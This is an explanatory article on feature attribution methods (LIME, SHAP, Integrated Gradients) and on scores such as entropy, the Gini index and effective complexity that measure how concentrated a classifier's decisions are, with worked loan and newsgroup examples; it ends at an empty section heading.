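# Scoring how concentrated a classifier's decisions are on a few features

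## What does it mean to decide on a few features?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email, or approval or refusal for a loan application. It works from features, the individual pieces of information it can read, such as a word, a pixel or a lab value. The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the fraction of test cases it puts in the right category. Accuracy doesn't measure which features the decisions depend on. Two equally accurate classifiers can use entirely different features, and one can rely on a single feature while the other adds up weak evidence from hundreds.

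Some researchers and software packages therefore report a second number, a concentration score, which rises as fewer features account for more of the decision. Some researchers also take a high score as a sign that the model is trustworthy. The score is easiest to understand in a linear model, where each feature's contribution can be read off directly.

### Weights, contributions and shares

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications on four features. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts 1.0, and refuses the loan if the total is above zero. The calculation for one invented applicant is as follows.

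| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution (weight × value) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, last two years | 4 | +0.9 | +3.6 | 59% |
| Debt, in tenths of annual income | 2 | +0.5 | +1.0 | 16% |
| Income, in tens of thousands of dollars | 4 | −0.3 | −1.2 | 20% |
| Years in current job | 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 5% |

The contributions add up to 3.1, the total is 2.1, and the bank refuses. Weights alone would be a poor guide to this decision because they depend on units. If the bank recorded income in single dollars, the income weight would shrink to −0.00003, but the contribution would stay at −1.2.

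An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature contributed to one decision. In this model, it equals the feature's contribution. A feature's share is its absolute attribution divided by the sum of all the absolute attributions, so missed payments have a share of 3.6/6.1, or 59%. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but it also hides their direction. For example, income has a 20% share in the refusal even though it counted against refusing.

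A second applicant has no missed payments, debts of 60% of income, an income of $30,000 and one year in the job. The contributions are 0, +3.0, −0.9 and −0.1, so the bank refuses again, and debt has a 75% share. Contributions to a single decision are called local importances. Global importance is a feature's contribution over a whole dataset. Averaged over these two applicants, debt comes first (2.0 against 1.8 for missed payments), although it played a small part in the first refusal.

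A model can therefore use many features overall and still decide each case on a few. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) reports that most common types of model already behave this way. It measures this by the number of features one must reset to a reference value to reverse a decision. A companion paper, *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024), gives the example of a loan refused for many delinquent payments, where resetting one feature is enough. Similarly, if the first applicant above had one missed payment instead of four, the total would fall to −0.6 and the bank would approve.

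### Attribution without readable weights

A deep network or a forest of a thousand decision trees has no single weight for each feature. Well-known attribution methods such as LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each feature a score to use instead.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a small linear model around one decision. It deletes random sets of words from a document, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits the linear model to those outputs, with copies closer to the original counting more. At most K words can have a non-zero weight in the linear model, and these weights are the attributions. The accompanying blog post, *LIME*, uses the sentence "I hate this movie", with variants such as "I hate movie" and "I this movie". Only removing "hate" should change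 the output much, so "hate" should receive most of the weight. The user chooses K, so the length of a LIME explanation depends partly on that choice.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. As described by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, it starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time, and credits each feature with the resulting change in expected output. In most models that change depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the average. Exact calculation requires the model's expected output for every subset of features. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.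 Practical versions work from samples. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution is weight × (value − average value).

Integrated Gradients is a method for neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, begin with the practitioner's habit of inspecting weight times input in linear models. The nearest thing to a weight in a network is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes. Gradient times input fails where the output has levelled off. Their example is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on: at x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for an output that depends on nothing else. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x, and accumulates the gradient along the way. The attribution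 of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

All three methods compare the input with something else, and the choice of comparison can change how concentrated a decision looks. Suppose the average loan applicant has one missed payment, debts of 30% of income, an income of $50,000 and five years in the job. SHAP's linear formula then gives the first applicant attributions of +2.7, −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The share attributed to missed payments rises from 59% to 73%, although the model and the applicant are the same.

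The attribution method also affects how concentrated a decision appears. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the path. SHAP, which averages over feature orders, gives each feature half. They call a preference between the two answers "somewhat subjective", yet a concentration score would treat the first as a decision on a single feature and the second as an even split. Sarpong and Commey show that changing the baseline can make the same difference within Integrated Gradients. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions from (½, ½) to (0, 1). They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

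This also happens with real models. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four explanation methods to one neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes, and got four conflicting explanations. Body mass index counted against diabetes under SHAP and in favour of it under Integrated Gradients.

### An accurate classifier with bad reasons

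The LIME paper gives the standard example of why attributions are useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, using 20 newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. The classifier reached 94.0% accuracy on posts held back for testing. LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples were in the atheism class. The word therefore predicted the class well within this collection, even though it has nothing to do with religion.

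The researchers then trained the same type of classifier on a cleaned version of the data, which left out many of the features they did not expect to carry over to new material. They tested both classifiers on 819 new web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

| Classifier | Usual test (newsgroup posts) | New religion web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

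A developer who looked only at the usual test would have picked the original classifier, which did little better than chance on the web pages. The cleaned classifier scored almost twelve points higher on them, although 69.0% is not a strong result either.

The researchers tested whether people could spot the better classifier without seeing the web-page results. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew the basics of religion and were not machine-learning experts. Each person saw the two classifiers' explanations of six documents side by side, with at most six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would perform better in the real world. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler procedure that removes the most influential words one by one. The documents were picked either at random or to cover the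 globally important words. One hundred people took part in each of the four combinations.

People were good at identifying the cleaned classifier in all four conditions, and did best with LIME and the selected documents. A blog summary that shares the paper's title, *Why should I trust you?* (2016), reports that best result as 89%. Most participants explained that one classifier clearly used more meaningful words. They could hardly have judged by the number of words, since the same six-word limit applied to both classifiers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that seeing the features helps people choose a model, but no evidence that they should prefer the model with fewer features.

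A follow-up used the same kind of knowledge to repair the original classifier. Over three rounds, workers chose words to delete by judging which ones made sense, and the researchers retrained the classifier without the deleted words. This raised accuracy on the web pages. With the selected documents, workers removed 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of those.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

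Concentration is how unequally the shares are spread. A refusal with 59% on missed payments is more concentrated than one with 25% on each of four features. Concentration doesn't depend on which features have the larger shares. If "missed payments" and "years in current job" swapped shares, it would stay the same.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the classifier relies on. One way to check it is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highly and see how the output changes. In *LIME*, a newsgroup classifier gives one post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the explanation assigns 0.14 of that to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". Removing both words should lower the probability to 0.31, and the actual result was close to that. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten features per case, so they could compare its explanations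 with the features the classifiers used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features.

Stability is how little an explanation changes after a change that should not matter much. For small changes to the input, the survey by Sarpong and Commey gives a formal condition that, for some constant L, the attributions of two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. One can also keep the input fixed and change the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) takes several models with equivalent predictions and averages the agreement between their attributions for a given case. It treats a score above 0.7 as high agreement, but warns that its thresholds fit its own experiments and should be used with care elsewhere.

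The remaining property is agreement with domain knowledge, which means that an informed person would accept the features as reasons. "Posting" fails this test. So does the patient ID number in a medical dataset mentioned by Ribeiro and colleagues, where the ID happened to correlate heavily with the right answer. A classifier that used only the ID would be as concentrated as possible, and an explanation that named the ID would be perfectly faithful.

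The two ideas researchers most readily confuse are faithfulness and domain knowledge. Rawal and colleagues point out that evaluations of image explanations often reward a method for highlighting the "correct" region, whether or not the model used it. A reader can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a pixel the model used is a sign of the category. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes artificial images in which the pixels on the right have no statistical relation to the category, yet several attribution methods gave them significant importance. Those methods may still have described the classifier correctly, because a linear model can use an uninformative pixel to subtract noise from an informative one.

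Surveys of explanation methods treat these properties as separate. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) lists compactness (how small an explanation is) and correctness (roughly, faithfulness) separately in its set of properties, known as Co-12. The labels can be misleading. *EXCODER* (2026), which applies Co-12 to time-series classifiers, measures "coherence" as agreement between attribution methods, but several methods can agree with one another and still highlight something a doctor would reject.

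### From few features to trust

The claim that a model deserves more trust if it relies on a few strong features has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is about explanations. According to the documentation of Xplique, a software library for explaining neural networks, "The better the explanation, the higher the Sparseness score." In BEExAI, another library, the goal is for one feature's share to approach 1 and the others to approach 0.

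The strong form is about the model. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) argues that a label may be right for the wrong reason if it rests on a weak feature instead of a dominant one. White fits a linear model to a classifier's predictions and measures the length of the weight vector for each label. A long vector means that cases with the label lie far from cases without it, and White treats this length as a diagnostic of whether the reasons are right or wrong.

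The claim has some support. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can be expected to follow a decision when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, whereas a loan officer can check three. Concentration may also be associated with stability. White compared six types of classifier on five datasets and found that their predictions largely agreed, but that they used different sets of features when no single feature dominated.

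White's measure doesn't quite measure concentration, though. The weights (3, 3, 3, 3) form a vector of length 6, while (4, 0, 0, 0) has length only 4, even though it puts all the weight on one feature. Good separation also doesn't make a reason legitimate, since a patient ID that tracks the diagnosis separates the sick from the healthy very well. A classifier's use of few features is a reason to trust it only if the attributions are faithful and reasonably stable, and someone who knows the subject has found the features sensible. Concentration is useful because it leaves that person fewer features to check, but the check is still necessary.

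Concentration scores go by several names. Xplique has "sparseness", BEExAI also has "complexity" (where lower means more concentrated), and *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) has "conciseness", which rewards "the use of few features with a high weight". "Soft score" is a descriptive term rather than the name of a standard metric. It contrasts with a hard count, which is the number of features whose weight is non-zero or above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, a feature whose weight falls from 0.051 to 0.049 drops out of the hard count, while a soft score barely changes. "Soft" also has unrelated uses in the same literature. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), "soft stability" concerns the fraction of small perturbations that leave a prediction unchanged. In *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and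 colleagues, 2025), "soft local completeness" concerns whether attributions add up properly within parts of an input.

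## How is concentration turned into a number?

Suppose a classifier with five features makes two decisions. In decision A, the features' shares of the total attribution are (0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05). In decision B, they are (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0, 0). It isn't obvious which decision is more concentrated, because A's top feature has a larger share but B uses fewer features. The common concentration scores rank these decisions differently, mainly because they treat small shares differently.

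In the formulas below, sᵢ is the share of feature i, and d is the number of features available to the classifier, including any that a decision doesn't use. The shares add up to 1, and d is 5 in this example.

### Counting features

The simplest score is the hard count of non-zero attributions. It runs from 1 to d, and a lower count means a more concentrated decision. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, use this count to measure an explanation's complexity. A has a count of 5 and B has a count of 2, so B is much more concentrated.

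The count is a weak measure because a share of 0.0001 adds as much to it as a share of 0.80. Hurley and Rickard (2008) compared fifteen measures from signal processing in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* and considered the count unsuited to most practical uses and "completely inappropriate" for noisy data. Attributions are often noisy. Methods that use random samples, such as practical versions of SHAP, can give a small non-zero attribution to a feature the classifier ignores.

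The usual remedy is a threshold, but the result can depend on its value. A still has five features at a threshold of 0.01, but at 0.06 it has one and B has two, so the ranking reverses. Explanations with the same count can also differ greatly in quality. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022) used a threshold of 0.0001 on one dataset and found the same count for Integrated Gradients and LIME, although LIME made twice as many mistakes on the paper's test of truthfulness.

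Top-k share adds up the k largest shares, so it needs no threshold. It ranges from k/d, when all shares are equal, to 1, and a higher value means more concentration. With k = 1, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.50. With k = 2, A scores 0.85 and B scores 1.00.

A related score fixes a fraction p of the total attribution, instead of the number of features k, and counts the fewest features whose shares add up to at least p. A lower count means more concentration. To cover 80% of the attribution, A needs one feature and B needs two. To cover 90%, A needs three and B still needs two. Both scores are easy to explain without the formulas, but which decision ranks as more concentrated depends on the choice of k or p.

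### Effective numbers of features

Soft scores use all the shares and need no cut-off. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, brought entropy into explanation research for this purpose. They call a share a "fractional contribution" and define the complexity of an explanation as the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ,

where a share of zero adds nothing. Entropy is 0 when one feature has everything and ln d when all shares are equal, so lower means more concentrated. It is 0.78 for A and 0.69 for B.

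The exponential of the entropy, e^H, is easier to interpret than those numbers. It is the number of equally weighted features that would have the same entropy, and it ranges from 1 to d. This effective number is 2.18 for A and 2.00 for B, so B is more concentrated. A's number is higher even though one feature has 80% of the attribution, because small shares add a lot to entropy for their size. A's four minor features together have only 20% of the attribution, but they contribute 0.60 of the total entropy of 0.78. B's three unused features add nothing.

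The sum of squared shares gives the opposite ranking:

Q = Σ sᵢ².

Q, the sum of the squared shares, runs from 1/d, when all shares are equal, to 1, when one feature has the entire share. Economists call this formula the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Its inverse, 1/Q, is another effective number of features, again between 1 and d. For A, Q is 0.64 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.65 and the effective number is 1.54. For B, Q is 0.50 and the effective number is 2.00. Squaring gives small shares very little weight, so A's four minor features contribute only 0.01 of the 0.65.

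The ratio of the sum to the largest value goes further in this direction, because it ignores how the remaining attribution is spread. It divides the sum of the absolute attributions by the largest one, which equals 1 divided by the largest share. It also runs from 1 to d, with lower values for more concentrated decisions, and is 1.25 for A and 2.00 for B. A decision with one share of 0.50 and four of 0.125 would also score 2.00.

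These scores belong to a single family, which ecologists know as Hill numbers:

N_q = (Σ sᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)).

The score equals the hard count at q = 0, e^H as q approaches 1, 1/Q at q = 2, and the ratio of the sum to the largest value as q grows without limit. B scores 2 for every q because it has two equal features. A's score falls from 5 to 1.25 as q increases, and drops below B's at a q of about 1.15. Whether A or B counts as more concentrated therefore depends on how much small shares should count, and that can't be decided by mathematics alone.

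Entropy is still used for language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies it to token attributions and also scores lists of only the top k items. Shortening a list can change the result considerably. Keeping only A's two largest features and recalculating their shares lowers e^H from 2.18 to 1.25, which makes A more concentrated than B. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), which compares definitions of explanation quality, describes entropy as computationally convenient but warns that it may not match how people think about complexity.

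### The Gini index

Economists developed the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, brought it into explanation research by applying it to the absolute values of attributions. They chose it because Hurley and Rickard had shown that it has several desirable properties. One sorts the shares from smallest to largest, writes s₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest, and calculates

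G = 1 − 2 Σ s₍ₖ₎ × (d − k + ½)/d.

The Gini index is 0 when all shares are equal and rises with concentration. With five features, the multipliers (d − k + ½)/d are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the smallest share has the largest multiplier. For A, the sum is 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3) + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.20. For B, it is 0.50 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.20. Both decisions therefore have an index of 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60.

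A and B tie because of how the index uses ranks. Moving some share from one feature to another changes the index by 2 × (amount moved) × (difference in rank)/d, as long as the order stays the same. Turning B into A means moving 0.45 out of one of B's two large features. Of this, 0.30 goes to the other large feature, one rank up, which raises the index by 0.12. The three unused features, which are one, two and three ranks down, get 0.05 each, which lowers the index by 0.12. The two changes happen to cancel. If A's shares were 0.84 for one feature and 0.04 for each of the other four, its index would be 0.64 and there would be no tie.

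| Score | One feature has everything | All shares equal | A | B | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard count | 1 | d | 5 | 2 | B |
| Top-1 share | 1 | 1/d | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Top-2 share | 1 | 2/d | 0.85 | 1.00 | B |
| Features needed for 80% | 1 | 0.8d, rounded up | 1 | 2 | A |
| Features needed for 90% | 1 | 0.9d, rounded up | 3 | 2 | B |
| Exponential of entropy, e^H | 1 | d | 2.18 | 2.00 | B |
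| Inverse sum of squares, 1/Q | 1 | d | 1.54 | 2.00 | A |
| Sum divided by largest | 1 | d | 1.25 | 2.00 | A |
| Gini index | 1 − 1/d | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |

### Six requirements for a sparsity measure

Hurley and Rickard tried to choose between measures by first listing six requirements that a good one should meet. Their paper calls concentration "sparsity" and explains the requirements in terms of wealth. Four of the six go back to the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on unequal incomes.

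| Requirement | Change to the attributions | Required effect on concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move some attribution from a larger feature to a smaller one, without reversing their order | Falls |
| Scaling | Multiply every attribution by the same positive number | None |
| Rising Tide | Add the same positive amount to every attribution, when they are not all equal | Falls |
| Cloning | Add an exact copy of the whole list | None |
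| Bill Gates | Keep increasing one attribution that is already large enough | Rises |
| Babies | Add a feature with zero attribution | Rises |

Scaling is the easiest to justify for attributions, because whether a classifier reports its output as a probability or a percentage should not affect how concentrated its decisions are. Robin Hood is close to a definition of concentration. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure with the Robin Hood and Scaling properties also has the Bill Gates property, and that if it has Cloning too, it also has the Babies property.

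Of their fifteen measures, only the Gini index met all six requirements. The Hoyer measure came second, failing only Cloning. It rescales the sum of squares, Q, to run from 0 to 1, using the formula (√d − 1/√Q)/(√d − 1). It is 0.81 for A and 0.66 for B.

Their comparison doesn't include top-k share, the number of features needed to cover a fraction, or the ratio of the sum to the largest value. It includes three entropy measures, all with poor results, but none is the entropy of the shares, and the closest one squares the values first. The table below therefore uses their results for Gini and Hoyer, and results that follow directly from the formulas for the other scores. Where a lower score means more concentration, "yes" refers to the score with its direction reversed.

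| Score | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard count (no threshold) | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Top-k share, k from 2 to d − 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Features needed to cover a fraction | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Sum divided by largest | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Exponential of entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
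| Inverse sum of squares | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hoyer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two entries differ from those in Hurley and Rickard. They define the hard count as the number of zeros, which goes up when one adds an unused feature, so their version meets Babies. They also report that √Q fails Rising Tide, which appears to be a mistake. In their own test case, adding 0.5 to each of the values (1, 3, 5) lowers Q from 0.43 to 0.41, as Rising Tide requires. They also prove that the Hoyer measure passes Rising Tide, and that measure always rises and falls with Q when d is fixed.

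The requirements justify rejecting the hard count but give little reason to prefer Gini to entropy. Cloning and Babies never apply to one classifier with a fixed list of features. Entropy, the sum of squares, Hoyer and Gini all meet the other four requirements, but they don't all rank A and B the same way. Robin Hood only ranks two decisions if a series of its transfers turns one into the other. No such series exists for A and B, because A has the larger top-1 share and B has the larger top-2 share.

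Other measures besides the Gini index can also meet all six requirements. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) reports that the PQ Index does. One can build others by dividing an effective number by d and subtracting the result from 1. Using e^H as the effective number gives 0.56 for A and 0.60 for B, while using 1/Q gives 0.69 for A and 0.60 for B. Both scores meet all six requirements, but they rank the two decisions in opposite orders.

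Cloning is the most debatable of the six, and Hurley and Rickard themselves call it "somewhat controversial". Suppose a bank accidentally stores every feature twice, and its model splits each weight equally between the copies. The Gini index stays the same, while A's effective number of features, calculated from the sum of squares, doubles from 1.54 to 3.08. The Gini result seems right for measuring how unequally the model treats its inputs, but the doubled number seems better when someone has to read through the features one by one.

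There is also a practical argument for Cloning. Hurley and Rickard drew larger and larger sets of numbers from the same distribution and expected a good measure to settle on a stable value. Only Gini, Hoyer and a measure based on kurtosis (how strongly a distribution peaks) did so. This stability matters when comparing classifiers with different numbers of features.

### The effect of unused features

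Babies has a less welcome consequence. A developer can raise the Gini index by adding features that the classifier never uses. Hurley and Rickard's proof of the property also shows how large the effect is. If the number of features goes from d to d′ and all the new ones have zero attribution, then

G′ = 1 − (d/d′) × (1 − G).

The table shows what happens when unused features are added to decision A. B's Gini index goes through exactly the same values.

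| Number of features, d | Gini of A | Highest possible Gini | e^H of A | Entropy of A divided by ln d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2.18 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2.18 | 0.17 |

The effective number doesn't change, because the decision still depends on the same five features in the same proportions. The last column is entropy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a common measure. It measures evenness, the opposite of concentration, and it also makes the decision look more concentrated as d grows.

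The highest possible Gini index is 1 − 1/d, which occurs when only one feature has a nonzero value. Chalasani and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, which is close enough for an image with thousands of pixels, but for a model with five features the maximum is 0.80. Dividing the index by 1 − 1/d makes the maximum 1, but the rescaled index no longer meets Cloning and still rises when unused features are added. For A, the rescaled index rises from 0.75 with five features to 0.99 with a hundred.

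If m of d features have equal shares and the rest have none, the Gini index is 1 − m/d. A value of 0.99 can therefore mean one feature out of 100 or ten features out of 1,000. Someone checking the reasons for a decision has ten times as many features to examine in the second case.

Chalasani and colleagues faced this problem in their experiments. Most of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is black. Their Mushroom dataset describes each mushroom by 22 categorical features, encoded as about 120 yes/no columns that are mostly zeros for any one mushroom. They point out that even an ordinarily trained model can get a high Gini index on such data, so they compared each specially trained model with an ordinary one on the same dataset and reported the difference in Gini index.

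A single Gini value means little without the number of features, d, and values from datasets with different d are not directly comparable. An effective number is better for reporting how many features a decision depends on.

### Effective complexity

All the scores so far use only a list of attributions, so if the attributions are wrong, the scores describe a wrong explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed effective complexity, which also tests the classifier. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that one must hold fixed to keep the prediction nearly the same while the others vary.

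The calculation starts by ranking the features by absolute attribution. One holds the top k features at their actual values, lets the others take different values from the data, and measures how far the new predictions are from the original one. This distance is the loss, ℓ. Effective complexity is the smallest k for which the average loss falls below a chosen tolerance ε:

k* = min {k : E[ℓ(y*, f) | top k features fixed] < ε},

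where y* is the original prediction and f is the classifier's output as the other features vary. It runs from 1 to d, and lower values mean a simpler explanation.

Suppose the classifier in the example adds up contributions equal to the shares and answers "yes" if the total is above a cut-off. A feature that is not held fixed can contribute anything from zero to its original amount. Suppose also that the tolerance is so small that any chance of a changed answer counts. With a cut-off of 0.75, A has an effective complexity of 1, because its leading feature guarantees a total of at least 0.80. B has an effective complexity of 2, because one of its features alone guarantees only 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.93, B still needs two features, but A needs four to guarantee a total of 0.95. A now has the higher effective complexity, although the attributions, and therefore all the scores in the previous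 sections, are unchanged.

Querying the model also helps to expose misleading attributions. An attribution method could produce the shares in A even though the classifier ignores the feature with the 0.80 share and needs all of the other four. Entropy and Gini would still give A its usual scores, but effective complexity would be 5, because preserving the prediction would require holding the other four features fixed as well as the top-ranked one.

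Another reason Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez had for the measure is that a plain count treats each feature separately and misses interactions between them. When effective complexity is low, a reader can ignore some features that affect the output only slightly, but the explanation is then less exact. The score also depends on the tolerance, the loss and how the other features vary, so two researchers can get different values from the same model and attributions. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez don't intend their metrics to replace studies involving people, but suggest using them to choose a small set of explanations for such a study.

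### Do the scores agree in practice?

A and B are invented to make the scores disagree, and the scores might disagree less on real attributions. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DocXEval* on models that read documents such as letters, forms and receipts. They covered 13 attribution methods, four models and eight datasets. The tasks were to classify whole documents, label individual words and answer questions about a page.

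The researchers first added up the attributions within each word and each small patch of the image. Without this step, methods that score every pixel would produce much longer lists than methods that score whole patches. They then calculated four complexity metrics:

- the fraction of features with a share above 0.001, which is a hard count with a threshold, divided by d
- entropy divided by ln d
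- the Gini index
- a version of effective complexity, also divided by d

Their version of effective complexity works in reverse, replacing features with neutral values 1% at a time, starting with the least important. It stops when the squared relative change in the output passes 0.1, a change of about 32%. The score is the fraction of features still in place. Using one fixed replacement is simpler than averaging over many possible values, as the original definition does.

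Saifullah and colleagues measured agreement between metrics using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two metrics produce the same ranking and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The thresholded count, entropy and Gini had correlations of about 0.54 to 0.66 with one another. Effective complexity correlated only very weakly with entropy and Gini, and not at all with the count. The results were similar for each type of task.

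At a correlation of 0.6, the two rankings are far from interchangeable, since one accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the other. An attribution method that does well on Gini will often do well on entropy, but there will be many exceptions. Some of the rankings were also uncertain. On the Gini index, most of the 13 methods did not differ from one another to a statistically significant degree, even where their average ranks were far apart.

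Saifullah and colleagues expected effective complexity to differ from the other three complexity metrics because it depends on the model's output for altered inputs, while they use only the attributions. Their result doesn't show which kind of metric is better. Effective complexity could differ because it detects attributions that don't match the model, or because replacing words and patches creates unnatural documents that the model handles badly. It is also slow to calculate. Metrics that remove features in order of importance took about three seconds per decision in the classification tasks, while the other three complexity metrics don't need to run the model.

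## How are the scores averaged?

Researchers usually score many decisions and average the scores over inputs, classes, training runs, datasets and test conditions, such as noise levels or patient groups, into one number. Each step involves a choice that can change the result several-fold.

### Averaging scores or averaging attributions

Suppose a classifier makes three decisions, each based entirely on a different feature. Each decision has an effective number of features of 1, so the mean is also 1. Averaging the attributions before scoring would instead give each feature a third of the pooled importance, so the effective number would be 3.

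Ecologists meet the same problem when they count species in a forest. They call the average diversity within a plot alpha and the diversity of all plots pooled gamma (van Dam, 2019, *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*). If every plot holds a single species found nowhere else, alpha is 1 and gamma is the effective number of species in the forest. Beta is gamma divided by alpha, and it measures how much the plots differ. For a classifier, beta is 1 when all decisions use the same features in the same proportions, and it is 3 in the example above.

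Alpha is useful to someone who has to understand one decision. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* argues that individuals care only about decisions made about themselves, so short explanations matter more to them than a small model. Gamma is useful to the organization that runs the classifier, which has to collect and audit every feature that matters to anyone. For the two loan applicants in the first section, the effective numbers based on squared shares are 2.4 and 1.6, with a mean of 2.0. Pooling their shares gives 2.9, because missed payments dominated one refusal and debt the other.

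Averaging attributions across decisions requires choosing how to handle their signs. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses two versions of global importance. One averages the signed attributions and then takes the absolute value, and the other averages the absolute values. If a feature contributes +2 to half the decisions and −2 to the rest, its importance is 0 in the first version and 2 in the second. The first version is meant to give less weight to features whose role varies. It is a poor basis for a concentration score, because a feature can influence every decision and still have an importance of 0.

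Pooling also requires a choice between raw attributions and shares. Ecologists face a similar choice between absolute and relative numbers of individuals, and *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* makes it depend on the aim of the study. Pooling raw attributions gives more influence to decisions with large totals. The first loan applicant's contributions have a total size of 6.1 and the second's 4.0. Debt mattered more in the second applicant's decision, so it has 40% of the pooled importance with raw contributions and 46% with shares.

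The order of averaging matters for training runs too. In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) trained four classifiers on different parts of the data to detect domain names generated by malware. They scored the explanations of each classifier and averaged the scores. Four classifiers that each relied on a single but different feature would look highly concentrated under this procedure, so Drichel and Meyer also measured how much the attributions varied between the four. Integrated Gradients gave sparser explanations than Deep Taylor, but its attributions varied more than twice as much. Drichel and Meyer suggest that several combinations of features may predict the same class well, which an average of the four concentration scores can't show.

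### Choosing a scale

Suppose the sum of squared shares, Q, is 1 on clean inputs and 0.1 on noisy ones. The effective numbers, 1/Q, are then 1 and 10, with a mean of 5.5. Averaging Q first gives 0.55, and inverting that gives about 1.8. Inverting the mean of Q never gives more than averaging the values of 1/Q, and the two agree only when Q is the same in every condition.

Alpha can't be the plain mean of the two conditions' effective numbers, because the average condition could then appear to use more features than both conditions together. Suppose the classifier's decisions depend equally on ten features for noisy inputs, and wholly on one of those ten for clean inputs. The effective numbers are 10 and 1, so their plain mean is 5.5. Pooling the two conditions equally gives one feature 55% of the importance and the other nine 5% each, for an effective number of 3.1.

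*Classifying Measures of Biological Variation* confirms that simple averaging fails for effective numbers and gives a power mean of order 1 − q as the remedy, where q is the order of the Hill number. For 1/Q (q = 2), this is the harmonic mean, which equals the inverse of the mean Q. For the exponential of entropy (q = 1), it is the geometric mean, which equals the exponential of the mean entropy. With this mean, two conditions with effective numbers of 1 and 10 would average 3.2.

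The plain mean is still the right average for finding how many features a person has to read per decision. If one decision is based on a single feature and another is based equally on ten, a person checking both has eleven features to read, or 5.5 per decision. A paper should state which average it uses, because "mean effective number" could refer to either 5.5 or 1.8. Neither number describes a typical decision here, so the separate values of 1 and 10 are more informative than either average.

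### Which decisions count, and how much

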